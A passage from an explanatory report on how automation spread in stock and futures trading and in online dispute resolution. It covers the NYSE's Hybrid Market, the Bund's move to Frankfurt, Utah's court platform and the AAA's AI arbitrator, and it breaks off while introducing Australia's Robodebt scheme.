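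The second job is deciding which orders to send. A pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares used to hire a broker, who either found one seller for the whole lot or stood on the exchange floor and bought a little at a time to avoid pushing the price up. An algorithm can do the same work by splitting the order into small pieces and picking the time, price and market for each, often trying to match the day's average price. Other algorithms post offers to buy and sell all day and try to earn the difference between the two prices, as dealers do.

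A market can automate the matching of buy and sell orders while people still choose every order. Automating the orders but not the matching is much harder, because an algorithm that splits an order into 200 pieces gains little if a person has to carry out each one. Automated matching, which the exchanges controlled, therefore made trading algorithms more useful.

### The specialist

On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), each stock had a specialist, a dealer who ran its auction. The specialist published the best prices on offer, executed trades by hand and sometimes traded for the firm's own account. The exchange had sent small orders to the floor electronically since 1976, but they waited there for a person to execute them. As late as January 2005, a small order that could trade at once took 10.1 seconds on average to execute.

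Members of the trading floor had an advantage because they could see an incoming order and decide whether to take the other side before anyone outside could react. The floor also had some benefits for everyone else, because brokers and specialists dealt with each other every day, so a broker who exploited private information could expect worse treatment next time.

Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, report that the floor handled 70% of the exchange's volume in 1990–91, 55% in 1997, about half in 1999 and slightly more than 20% in June 2006. In log-odds, the electronic share rose by about 0.1 a year in the 1990s. The floor's decline became noticeable in 2002, around the time the exchange started publishing its order book to traders outside the building. If the floor still had half the volume at the start of that year, the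 electronic share then rose by about 0.3 a year. That is faster, but these figures don't show a jump.

### Rival markets and penny prices

By law, a system that brings together many people's orders to buy and sell is an exchange, which has to police its members and file rule changes with the SEC. Regulation ATS, which the SEC adopted in 1998, exempted "alternative trading systems" from these requirements if they registered as brokers and met lighter conditions. Some of these systems, called electronic communication networks, also put their best prices into the national price feed, so investors everywhere could see them. A firm with a good matching program could now compete with the NYSE without becoming an exchange.

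Electronic networks were already trading the shares of companies listed on NASDAQ, the NYSE's main rival, before 1998, so the rule permitted an existing business. NYSE-listed shares stayed mostly on the trading floor for years after the rule, so permission alone did little there, as with document review.

In early 2001, the exchanges cut the smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent. Offers that used to pile up at a few prices spread out over many, and the number of shares available at the best price fell sharply. An investor who wanted 30,000 shares now had more reason to break up the order and watch many prices at once, tedious work for a person that a program could do easily. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed, so human dealers earned less per trade.

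This is a plausible cost shock, but it is hard to measure. Hendershott and colleagues started their data in February 2001 because the change had altered trading so much that earlier figures weren't comparable.

### The 2003 experiment

Clerks on the NYSE floor typed in the best prices for each stock by hand and, by 2003, could barely keep up. The exchange also wanted them to manage a new type of quote for large orders, so it wrote software, known as autoquote, to publish the best prices whenever the order book changed. The new quote failed and the exchange dropped it in 2005, but it kept autoquote.

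Algorithms benefited because they could now see the current price almost at once. The exchange had no plan to promote them, and it introduced autoquote in stages. Six large, active stocks got it on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others followed over the next two months, and the rest got it on 27 May. This made a good natural experiment because, on any day in between, Hendershott and colleagues could compare stocks that had autoquote with stocks that did not yet have it, so anything that affected the whole market that day would cancel out.

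Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld couldn't see which orders came from algorithms, so they counted electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports). Algorithms send and cancel far more orders than people do. In a later version of their paper (2008), they quote a Nasdaq executive who said that customers had once sent about one order for each trade and had since come to send as many as 50. To allow for growth in trading, they divided each stock's dollar volume by its number of messages. In the largest fifth of stocks, volume per message fell from about $7,000 in early 2001 to $1,100 at the end of 2005.

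Over those five years, stocks generally became cheaper to trade as their message traffic grew, but the relationship reversed when the researchers removed changes common to the whole market. Correlation alone couldn't show whether more message traffic made trading cheaper, so they needed the experiment.

For the experiment, they used daily data on 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. They measured trading costs by the half-spread, the distance between a price and the midpoint of the best buying and selling offers. The *quoted* half-spread uses the published prices, and the *effective* half-spread uses the price the trader paid. One part of the effective half-spread is what the dealer keeps, measured against the midpoint five minutes later. The other is what the dealer loses because the price moved the trader's way, which happens when traders know something the dealer doesn't.

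The estimates below, from Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), show the change in basis points (hundredths of a percent) when volume per message falls by $100, which indicates more algorithmic trading.

| Stocks by size | Quoted half-spread | Effective half-spread | Part the dealer keeps | Part lost to informed traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fifth | −0.52 | −0.18 | +0.35 | −0.53 |
| Second fifth | −0.42 | −0.32 | +0.76 | −1.07 |
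| Third fifth | −0.43 (may be chance) | −0.35 (may be chance) | +1.03 | −1.39 |

The estimates for the two smallest groups are too imprecise to be useful, partly because most of those stocks got autoquote on the same final day. For the largest stocks, a typical variation of $454 in volume per message would narrow the effective half-spread by about 0.8 basis points, from an average of 3.6.

The researchers had expected algorithms to cut trading costs by competing with dealers and reducing their income. Instead, dealers earned more on each trade. They also lost much less to informed traders, probably because algorithms could cancel out-of-date offers before anyone took them. The specialists' share of trading in large stocks fell, so the gain seems to have gone to other dealers, perhaps because few firms had good algorithms at first.

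The method assumes that the whole effect of autoquote came through algorithms, but fresher published prices might have narrowed spreads even if only people had been trading. The evidence that autoquote made trading cheaper in large stocks is therefore stronger than the evidence that algorithms did.

Message traffic in the most active stocks rose by about 50% while the exchange phased in Autoquote. But traffic in the largest stocks grew by about 50% a year on average between early 2001 and the end of 2005, from about 35 messages a minute to 250. The rise in the months of the phase-in was therefore no bigger than a normal year's growth, and some of it would have happened anyway. Autoquote seems to have brought forward, by some months, growth in algorithmic trading that was already under way.

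### The end of protection for slow quotes

Until the mid-2000s, a national rule discouraged markets from "trading through" a better price displayed elsewhere. If the NYSE floor showed shares for sale at $20.00 and an electronic market had them at $20.01, the electronic market was not supposed to sell while the better offer stood. It could send the buyer's order to the floor and wait, but by then the $20.00 offer might be gone. The rule protected a price that took ten seconds to reach as much as one that took a fraction of a second, which shielded the floor from faster rivals.

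The SEC adopted Regulation NMS in June 2005. The regulation still barred markets from trading at a worse price than one quoted elsewhere, but only when traders could reach the better price automatically. If the NYSE kept executing trades by hand, other markets could ignore its prices.

The New York Stock Exchange already executed some orders automatically, but only those for up to 1,099 shares. Customers had to request the service specifically and wait 30 seconds before using it again. The exchange's new Hybrid Market raised the limit to a million shares, removed the wait and made automatic execution the default. Specialists also got their own algorithms. If a price moved too far too fast, the system switched that stock back to a manual auction. The exchange introduced these changes stock by stock between 6 October 2006 and 24 January 2007.

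Hendershott and Moulton compared 500 of these stocks with 500 similar Nasdaq stocks. From the month before a stock's switch to the month after, the floor's share of its volume fell from 15% to 11%. That raised the log-odds of electronic trading by 0.36, more than the rise in a typical year since 2002. Of all the changes at the NYSE, this one comes closest to a sudden jump coinciding with a dated event. But the floor's share was also falling before and after the switch, so Hybrid did not cause all of the drop.

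Orders went through faster, but spreads and short-term price swings increased relative to Nasdaq, and the increase lasted. Trades that stayed on the floor also got more expensive, perhaps because brokers who met less often had less reason to cooperate. Since automatic execution was not cheaper in every way, that cannot be why the exchange switched. The exchange gave three reasons: customers wanted the choice, volume was growing, and Regulation NMS protected only fast markets. It had filed its first Hybrid proposal in 2004, before the SEC adopted the regulation, which suggests it saw the change coming or would have automated anyway.

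### Where the trading went

The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a request for public comment, shows how much trading in NYSE-listed shares changed in under five years.

| Trading in NYSE-listed shares | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of volume the NYSE itself handled | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| Time to execute a small order at the NYSE | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
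| Shares traded per day, all markets | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

A footnote to the SEC paper gives the NYSE's share as 30.6% in June 2008, so most of the fall came before that month. It was down to 24.5% by October 2008 and had hardly moved a year later.

The exchange's trading volume fell far less than its market share. Multiplying its share by total volume gives about 1.7 billion shares a day in 2005 and 1.5 billion in 2009. Nearly all the growth in trading went to its electronic competitors. Some traders must have left the floor, but much of the new volume probably came from strategies that hadn't been practical when an order took ten seconds.

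The SEC described the result as the culmination of a decades-long trend, and noted that the change was faster and more recent in NYSE stocks than in others. Both descriptions are reasonable, because electronic trading had been growing since the 1970s but the old trade-through rule let the NYSE postpone part of the change. When that protection ended, the postponed part took place within a few years.

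Algorithms also did much of the trading in Germany, where Regulation NMS didn't apply. Terrence Hendershott and Ryan Riordan studied the 30 large companies in the DAX index in January 2008, using data in which the Frankfurt exchange had marked orders from algorithms. Algorithms accounted for 52% of the volume of orders that traded immediately and 64% of the volume of limit orders that had to wait. American rules can't explain those figures, but cheaper computers and an exchange that already matched orders electronically may have been enough. Data from one month can't show how quickly the change happened.

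### How London lost the Bund

The clearest jump in the history of trading happened in futures. A Bund future is a contract to buy or sell ten-year German government bonds at a set price on a later date. From 1988, Bund futures traded at LIFFE, a London exchange where traders shouted and signalled to each other in a pit. In November 1990 the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB, later Eurex), an electronic exchange in Frankfurt, launched an almost identical contract.

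Traders prefer the busiest market because a large order moves the price less there, so DTB, the newer exchange, needed help. The German banks that had founded it agreed in 1991 to keep offering prices there, and its market share reached almost 20% that July. The share then rose to about 30% and stayed there from 1992 to 1996, as Cantillon and Yin report in *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (2007). An observer in 1996 could have concluded that the two exchanges would share the market indefinitely.

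The table's 1997 figures come from Pirrong's *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (2005). The 1998 figures for January, February and July come from Hulse's *The end of Liffe as we know it* (1998), and those for March and April come from Verity's *Liffe still losing ground to rival* (1998), both in the Independent. The July figure is for a typical day.

| Month | Share traded in Frankfurt | Log-odds | Average monthly change |
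|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 35% | −0.62 | – |
| December 1997 | 40% | −0.41 | 0.02 |
| January 1998 | 56.5% | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| February 1998 | 61% | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| March 1998 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| April 1998 | 81% | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| July 1998 | 97% | 3.39 | 0.65 |

By October, Frankfurt's share was more than 99.9%. The trend broke sharply in January and the rise then sped up, whereas an ordinary S-curve would have kept the monthly change constant.

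Sources disagree about the two exchanges' market shares in 1997. Cantillon and Yin put them almost level by December, and Pirrong's own estimate that London lost 1.1 points a month that year implies about 47% for Frankfurt. From 47%, January's step would be about 0.4, still around eight times the average monthly change in 1997.

Pirrong attributes the timing to price. On 1 January 1998 DTB abolished its joining and annual fees for many members and capped trading fees, so medium and large traders paid no fee on additional contracts. LIFFE didn't cut its fees until 27 March. Counting both fees and the effect on the price, a trade of 100 contracts was still about $4 a contract cheaper on LIFFE in October 1997. By November it was about 15 cents a contract cheaper on DTB, and the January cut roughly tripled that small difference. Pirrong concludes that a cost difference of about 3% can tip a market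 of this kind.

The advantage of being the busiest market seems to have mattered mainly at the end. Pirrong found that a large order's effect on the price hardly changed as daily volume fell from 200,000 contracts to 120,000, but grew steeply as volume fell from 120,000 to 40,000. Trading in London became noticeably worse only in March, after the exchange had lost its majority share. Then each trader who left gave the others more reason to leave, as in the model where adopters gain from others' adoption.

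Cantillon and Yin emphasise access instead. At first, a firm needed an office in Germany to trade on DTB. A European directive that took effect in January 1996 let firms in other EU countries trade there remotely, and American regulators allowed US firms to do so soon after. Remote access was useful only because DTB was electronic, since pit traders had to be on the exchange floor. DTB's membership grew from a low of 62 to a high of 309 during the 1990s, while LIFFE's stayed around 150, and most of the new members had never belonged to LIFFE. Cantillon and Yin estimate that the hidden costs of joining an exchange, such as setting up an office, were three to four times the official joining fee, and that the new access rules reduced them significantly. They call these results preliminary.

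The two explanations are fairly compatible. Easier access can explain Frankfurt's slow gains from late 1996, and the fee cut can explain the break in January. The directive alone didn't cause a jump, and a fee cut in 1993, when few foreign firms could join, would probably have had much less effect.

London couldn't reverse the change. In July 1997 LIFFE's board had called open outcry, or trading by shouting, "the fairest and most efficient" system. By March 1998 it was planning an electronic one, and in June 98% of voting members backed the plan. But the new system and a cut of 17 pence in LIFFE's 42 pence fee came after the traders had moved, and the Bund stayed in Frankfurt. This is an example of hysteresis, since a few cents a contract had helped start the move but the fee cut didn't undo it.

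The Bund's move was a jump in automated matching only. People at screens still decided what to trade, so the move provides little evidence of how fast algorithms replaced traders.

### Why corporate bonds lagged

Electronic trading spread slowly in company bonds, which lacked a busy central market. A large company usually has one main class of shares but may have dozens of bonds, each with its own interest rate and repayment date. Many of these bonds don't trade at all on a typical day, so their order books would be empty most of the time. Investors telephoned dealers for a price instead. Electronic platforms that opened around 2000 mostly moved these requests onto a screen, and dealers still set the prices. Two decades later, platforms handled less than half the volume of even the safer American company bonds.

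Hendershott and colleagues point out that an algorithm can be expensive to develop and may need adjusting for each security, so firms should use it first where it will trade most. Consistent with this, they found that autoquote clearly increased message traffic in large stocks but barely did in small ones. This is the probit model applied to securities instead of farms. By that logic, bonds would automate gradually, starting with small trades in the most active issues. Bonds also had no Regulation NMS, and no single exchange that could force the others to switch by switching itself.

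### A crash and an empty floor

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, with some shares trading for a cent, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The SEC and the futures regulator traced much of this "flash crash" to one fund's algorithm, which was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, whatever the price. Other firms' algorithms passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The futures exchange disputed how much this one order mattered. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return.

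The 2010 flash crash gave investors and regulators a strong reason to give up on algorithms, but regulators added safeguards instead. By June they had introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading in a single stock after a sudden move, and a senior NYSE executive welcomed them at an SEC meeting that month. By December the SEC had also proposed a combined record of orders across all markets and reporting by very large traders. Investors didn't go back to the NYSE either. Its share of trading in its own listed stocks was about 26% that September, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Market Structure Is the Topic for SEC Speech* (2010), almost the same as before the crash.

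Going back to human traders would have been very difficult by then. In June 2010, an SEC official noted that some estimates put high-frequency traders, firms that trade very fast for their own account, at 50% or more of trading volume. The estimates varied widely, and "high-frequency trader" has no agreed definition. Trading that uses machine learning is even harder to measure, because a fixed rule and a trained model can send the same order.

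The NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of Covid-19 and ran entirely electronically. It could do this at short notice because computers already handled nearly all its trading. Floor brokers still had a role, especially in the auction that sets each day's closing price. Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Roesch found in *Does Floor Trading Matter?* that the closure made the market work less well, consistent with Hendershott and Moulton's findings for 2006.

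The NYSE began to reopen its floor on 26 May, so being forced to trade entirely by computer for two months had little lasting effect on how the exchange worked. Unlike LIFFE's pit in 1998, the New York floor had not lost its market, and the exchange needed only to let the brokers back in.

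## Why did online dispute resolution grow in some places and stall in others?

When Covid-19 closed courthouses in March 2020, most courts were less prepared than the New York Stock Exchange because many still relied on people appearing in person. American courts responded partly by buying online dispute resolution software. eBay and PayPal had pioneered these tools to settle millions of disputes with little human oversight, according to The Markup's *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms?* (2022).

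Some court versions attracted very few users, even where the same people supplied the software. The most important difference seems to be whether anyone could make both sides take part.

### How much the software decides

Online dispute resolution covers four quite different degrees of automation:

1. *Online filing.* People send in claims and evidence through a website, and a person decides.
2. *Guided negotiation.* The platform passes messages between the two sides and suggests next steps, but they decide whether to settle. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Offers a New Way to Access Local Courts* describes court platforms that also explain the law and steer users towards a suitable procedure.
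3. *Software-proposed settlement.* In blind bidding, for example, each side secretly enters a figure. If an insurer offers $8,000, the claimant would take $9,000, and they have agreed to split any small gap, the software settles the claim at $8,500.
4. *Machine decision.* The software decides who wins.

Most online dispute resolution belongs to the first two groups, which move the procedure online but leave the decision to people.

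The main systems also differ in what happens when one side ignores them.

| System | What the software does | Who can compel use | If the other side does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay and PayPal | Guides negotiation and makes some decisions | The company, which controls the payment | The company can refund the buyer |
| Domain-name disputes | Takes filings | The registrar, through its contract with the name's owner | A human panel decides anyway |
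| European Union platform | Takes filings | Nobody | The complaint closes after 30 days |
| British Columbia's tribunal | Guides negotiation | The province, by statute | The tribunal can decide without them |
| Utah small claims courts | Guides negotiation | The court | The defendant can lose automatically |
| Collin County, Texas | Guides negotiation | The court, but with no penalty | The case goes to trial |
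| AI arbitrator | Drafts the decision | Nobody | The case takes the ordinary route |

### Marketplaces that control the money

Online retailers settle more than 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without a mediator or judge, according to *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (National Center for State Courts, 2020). The Center, which advises American courts, gives the figure for online retailers in general, though people often attribute it to eBay alone.

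The 90% figure doesn't measure how often software decides. When a seller refunds a buyer after one message, the dispute is settled without a mediator, but the seller made the decision. Still, 60 million disputes a year is about 160,000 a day, so staff could probably examine only a small share of them.

A marketplace can make buyers and sellers use its online dispute system because it controls the payment. If a buyer reports a missing parcel, the company can check the courier's tracking record and return the money, whether or not the seller replies. It also has current contact details for both sides, and the seller usually wants to keep selling there. A court dealing with a borrower who has moved house has none of these advantages.

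Once the company adopts the system, every dispute on its site goes through it, and no seller has to reach a threshold first. This power is stronger than the one Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had over mortgage lenders, who could still sell them loans that people had underwritten.

### Compulsory since 1999: domain names

Someone who registers a web address that copies a company's trademark can lose the address without a court case. ICANN, the organisation that manages the domain name system, launched the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy in December 1999. Registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, have to include the policy in their contracts, so anyone who buys a name under a general ending such as .com accepts it. The trademark owner files a complaint online, and one or three human panellists decide the case. If the complaint succeeds, the registrar transfers or cancels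 the name unless the registrant goes to court within ten business days.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, is the most popular place to file. The counts below for 2000 to 2019 come from WIPO. The 2021 figure comes from Mewburn Ellis' *Covid pandemic sparks significant increase in domain name disputes*, which also implies the 2020 figure. The last three come from Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026).

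| Year | Cases | Average yearly change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,857 | – |
| 2003 | 1,100 | −16% |
| 2010 | 2,696 | +14% |
| 2019 | 3,693 | +4% |
| 2020 | 4,204 | +14% |
| 2021 | 5,128 | +22% |
| 2023 | 6,192 | +10% |
| 2024 | 6,168 | 0% |
| 2025 | 6,282 | +2% |

WIPO's caseload under the policy jumped from one case in 1999 to 1,841 in 2000 (WIPO 2002). There was no slow early stage because the contracts bound every registrant at once. But the caseload then fell by about 40% in three years, perhaps because trademark owners had worked through the names that people grabbed in the 1990s. The contracts require registrants to take part once someone complains, but they don't control how many people complain.

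The pandemic seems to have caused the rise in 2020 and 2021, as more business moved online and gave cheats more to copy. Cases didn't fall back afterwards. If they had kept growing at their 2010–2019 rate, there would have been about 4,600 in 2025, and the actual number was 38% higher. But a trend line that starts at the low point of 2003 gives about 5,800, which the actual number exceeds by 8%. Whether the pandemic seems to have raised the caseload permanently or mostly brought forward later growth therefore depends on which years we treat as normal.

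The decisions themselves are not automated. WIPO has handled over 80,000 cases in 25 years, and its panellists have been wary of AI even in the parties' arguments. One panel wrote in 2025 that AI-generated responses "are unlikely to inspire confidence" unless someone had checked them thoroughly.

### The EU platform that traders could ignore

In February 2016 the European Union opened a platform for people who had complaints about online purchases. A consumer filled in a form, the platform passed it to the trader, and the trader had 30 days to agree to use an approved dispute body, such as an ombudsman. People at that body then handled the case. EU law required online traders to link to the platform from their websites, but not to accept any complaint.

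In the first year 1.9 million people visited and consumers submitted more than 24,000 complaints, according to Conflict of Laws' *Functioning of the ODR Platform* (2017). The platform automatically closed 85% of them when the 30 days ran out. The European Commission's *Functioning of the European ODR Platform* (2021) shows how few complaints got through in 2020:

- 3.3 million people visited.
- 17,461 of them submitted a formal complaint, and 30,319 used a newer option to contact the trader directly first.
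- The platform closed 89% of the formal complaints after 30 days without an agreement, traders refused 6%, and consumers withdrew 4%.
- 1% reached a dispute body, or about 175 cases.

The software's only decision was to close a complaint when the trader hadn't agreed in time, so in practice it nearly always decided for the trader.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) considers several explanations for the low use of the EU's online dispute resolution platform. Most visitors left within seconds. When the Commission improved the home page to explain the procedure better, requests fell, so lack of information wasn't what held consumers back. Only 2% of traders agreed to a request, and most stayed silent, "as participation is not compulsory". The dispute bodies rejected about half of the roughly 400 cases that reached them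 each year as ineligible.

Traders lost nothing by staying silent, but might have to pay a refund if they agreed to take part. They also gained nothing when other traders joined, so in the terms of the adoption model, no influence between institutions could start a cascade. Making the platform cheaper or easier to use would have changed little.

But the count of 200 cases a year understates what the platform did. About 40% of traders contacted the consumer privately to settle the matter, although some of them would probably have settled without the platform. In the Commission's 2020 survey, 20% of responding consumers said their dispute had been resolved, on the platform or elsewhere. The platform also had stronger competitors by then, because the big marketplaces had built their own complaint systems since the Commission proposed the platform in 2011.

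The European Union's online dispute resolution platform cost about €600,000 a year to maintain, or €3,000 for each case that a dispute body accepted. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), it stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July. The Commission's replacement only provides information. Digital Watch's *ADR deadline falls for European Commission digital consumer redress tool* gives 20 April 2026 as the replacement's deadline.

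EU lawmakers have since changed traders' obligations, but only slightly. Under *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), a trader must normally tell a dispute body within 20 working days whether it will take part. If it doesn't answer, the body may treat the silence as a refusal and close the case. The lawmakers noted that several countries had made participation compulsory in particular sectors and that both consumers and traders had benefited, but they left each country to decide whether to do the same.

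### A tribunal with power from a statute

The Canadian province of British Columbia introduced online dispute resolution through legislation rather than persuasion. Its Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 to handle disputes between owners in shared buildings. It took over small claims of up to C$5,000 in 2017 and some road-accident claims in 2019.

A free online tool first asks people about their problem and suggests what they can do themselves. If they apply to the tribunal, they can negotiate online, and then a staff member tries to help them reach an agreement. If that fails, a tribunal member decides, usually from written evidence. Someone who ignores a claim can lose by default, and a court can enforce the tribunal's orders.

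The tribunal's reach therefore grew in steps, each time legislators added a kind of dispute. An association of trial lawyers challenged the expansion into accident claims, arguing that the province couldn't take such cases from the courts. The province's Supreme Court largely agreed in March 2021. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling two to one in May 2022, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal. The case concerned the constitutional role of judges. It wouldn't have settled whether software may decide claims, because people make the tribunal's decisions.

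### A Texas court with no penalty

In September 2019 a court in Collin County, Texas, began using an online platform for debts and small claims of up to $10,000. The platform, Modria, came from former eBay and PayPal staff, so this is a fairly direct test of using the marketplaces' approach in a court, without their control over payment. The two sides had 45 days to negotiate by message and could ask for a mediator at $40 each. The court notified them that they were required to use the platform, but if they didn't, the case went to trial on the date already set.

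Shestowsky and Shack (2022), in *Online Dispute Resolution for Debt and Small Claims Cases*, followed the pilot for its full twelve months:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Filed | 2,148 |
| Defendant answered the claim | 698 |
| Court put the case on the platform | 341 |
| At least one side used it | 170 |
| Both sides used it | 81 |

Both sides used the platform in under 4% of the cases filed. In many cases the parties never had the option, because the court lacked an email address for one side or the defendant never answered. Only one of the ten litigants who answered the researchers' survey remembered getting any information about the platform. The court had also put off publicising it because of its technical faults.

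When both sides did use the platform, 73% of cases ended before trial, about the same share as in other cases. Shestowsky and Shack conclude that the platform would probably work as well as in-person mediation if more people used it. That is reasonable, but the 81 pairs who took part may have been those most willing to settle, so the result might not hold for people whom a court pressed to take part.

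Use is considerably lower because both sides have to act. Across the 341 cases, 37% of the sides did something on the platform. If they had acted independently, both would have taken part in about 46 cases. Both took part in 81, perhaps because a message from one side sometimes drew in the other, or because the court had better contact details in some cases.

### Utah's penalty for not registering

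Utah's pilot carried a penalty for not taking part. *Utah Small Claims Court Launches New Online Dispute Resolution Pilot Program* (Wilmet, 2018) describes how the small claims court in West Valley City began requiring plaintiffs to register on its platform within seven days of filing, starting in September 2018. Defendants had 14 days after receiving the claim and could ask for an exemption. A defendant who did nothing could face a default judgment, in which the court orders payment because the defendant didn't respond.

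The first aim listed for the pilot, in the list the ADR Institute of Canada reprints, was to lower default rates. Whether it did depends on whose figures we use.

| Source of the figures | Default rate before | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Constandinos Himonas, who led the project (early figures) | 71% | 54% |
| The Markup, West Valley City | 43% | 59% |
| The Markup, Orem | 51% | 46% |

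The early figures come from Law360's *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice?*, and the others from The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah's Chatroom Justice Program* (2022). Their rates for the pilot after the change are fairly close, at 54% and 59%. They differ more on the rate before it, so they probably counted different sets of cases. The Markup's figures are easier to trust because it published its data and method.

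One study compared two years of West Valley City cases before the platform with nearly two and a half years after it. The overall default rate rose 16 points from 43%, which led to 603 more default judgments than if the rate had not changed. Five payday lenders filed 83% of all the cases. The default rate for business claims rose from 46% to 62%, while the rate for claims by individuals barely changed, at about one in five. On these figures, a shift towards business claims would explain only about one point of the overall rise.

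This comparison has no control group, and its last ten months fell in the pandemic, which could have pushed up defaults on its own. Defaults fell slightly in Orem, which started later, though there is less data for it. So the evidence that the platform caused the rise is only suggestive.

The summons may have kept people off the platform. Its warning about the 14-day limit was on the third of five pages, followed by a web address 55 characters long. Researchers at the University of Arizona told the courts about this risk in 2020, and the courts issued a better version in February 2022. A payday lender that files hundreds of claims only has to learn the system once, but a borrower is usually new to it and has two weeks to respond.

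The National Center for State Courts found that, with online dispute resolution, most cases ended five weeks sooner on average, and cases the parties couldn't settle online had fewer in-person hearings. But a case also ends quickly when the defendant misses a 14-day deadline, so some of the time saved may have come from defendants who never took part.

However, a study in *Selection and Decision in Judicial Process around the World*, edited by Yun-chien Chang, found that a small claims platform made defaults less likely. Both findings could be right, because Utah was the only place The Markup examined where defendants could automatically lose their case by failing to register. In the other places, a defendant who ignored the platform got an ordinary hearing.

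Randomised trials could separate a platform's effect from other influences, but courts rarely allow them. *Online Dispute Resolution of Low-Level Court Proceedings* (Greiner, Gu and O'Sullivan, 2023) describes two attempts at such trials by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab. The lab couldn't compare having a platform with not having one, so it had to randomise smaller things, such as extra information. The paper concludes that the claimed benefits are unproven and probably depend on the platform's design.

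### What the pandemic changed

The pandemic suddenly made in-person hearings dangerous or impossible in every court at the same time. The biggest change was the move to hearings by video and telephone. Texas courts, which had never held a civil hearing by video, held about 1.1 million remote proceedings in roughly the first year. The US Supreme Court began hearing arguments by telephone in May 2020.

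Some of the courts' pandemic changes lasted. The U.S. Supreme Court returned to its courtroom in October 2021 but kept the live audio broadcast it had started during the closure. Texas changed its civil rules in 2023 so that judges could keep holding some hearings remotely. The move to remote hearings was one of the sharpest jumps in the history of court procedure, but it automated no decisions, because judges still decided the cases.

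Adoption of online dispute resolution was less consistent. In Collin County, few people used the platform even while the courthouse was closed from 13 March to 1 June 2020, when an online alternative should have been especially useful. New Mexico suspended its system for consumer debt in July 2021, and auditors called it "ineffective and inefficient" at $150,000 a year. Utah, however, had extended its platform to 29 courthouses by March 2022. Utah Courts later listed those in Salt Lake City, Provo and Ogden among the users.

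Visits to the EU platform from April to June 2020 were 30 to 40% higher than a year earlier, and a quarter of that year's complaints concerned airlines, presumably over cancelled flights. But traders could still ignore complaints, and 99% never reached a dispute body. The pandemic increased demand for remote procedures but gave those who ran the voluntary ones no power over the other side. The Da Silva Moore ruling on document review likewise removed only one of several obstacles.

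### AI arbitrators

Until recently, large dispute organisations did not use software in the decision itself. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) changed this on 3 November 2025, when it opened an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private arbitrator decide instead of a court. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called the AI arbitrator the first tool that a major arbitration body had used to generate awards, which are binding decisions.

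The software takes only cases between two parties that need no hearing because the documents are enough, with claims of up to $25,000, according to the National Law Review. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards. A case goes through four steps:

1. The software reads both sides' documents and summarises their claims.
2. Each side checks that the summary is right, as AAA-ICDR (2025) explained at the launch.
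3. The software analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues it, according to a guide from AAA-ICDR (2025).

Whether this is a machine decision depends on how often arbitrators change the drafts in the fourth step. If they rewrite a third of them, the software is an assistant, but if they change one in a hundred, it largely settles the outcome. The AAA doesn't seem to have published this rate. The Kentucky bail cases suggest that people lean towards a recommendation when following it protects them from blame, though those judges decided within minutes and an arbitrator has more time.

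The AAA has not published how many cases the AI arbitrator has handled, so outsiders can't tell whether use is growing. It may start slowly because both sides have to choose it. An AAA official stressed that "no one can force you to do it". If each side would accept in 30% of disputes, independently of the other, both would accept in only 9%. A party that expects to lose may also prefer a slower procedure.

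That could change if companies put the AI arbitrator in their standard contracts before any dispute arises. The AAA plans to cover disputes between insurers and the hospitals or doctors they pay next. A few large insurers deal with the same hospitals repeatedly, so one agreement between an insurer and a hospital group could bring in thousands of cases at once. Opting in would still be voluntary, but use could jump as it would under a mandate.

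In March 2026 the AAA launched a related product that does not require both parties' consent. The simulator gives one party a confidential, non-binding prediction based only on that party's documents. Lawyers can use it to decide whether to settle, so it could influence many disputes that are not counted as AI awards.

Courts and legislators have begun to limit the use of AI in dispute resolution. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. The EU's 2025 directive on consumer disputes says that dispute bodies should tell the parties in advance if software will influence the decision, and that either party should be able to ask for a qualified person to review the outcome.

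## When do rulings and scandals reverse automation?

Governments have switched off several systems that decided or sorted cases about their citizens, though regulators let algorithmic trading continue after the flash crash of 2010. European courts and regulators have also acted against private firms, but with less visible effects on how much those firms automate.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

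Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't produce old payslips, the software used income averaging, which spreads a year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights.

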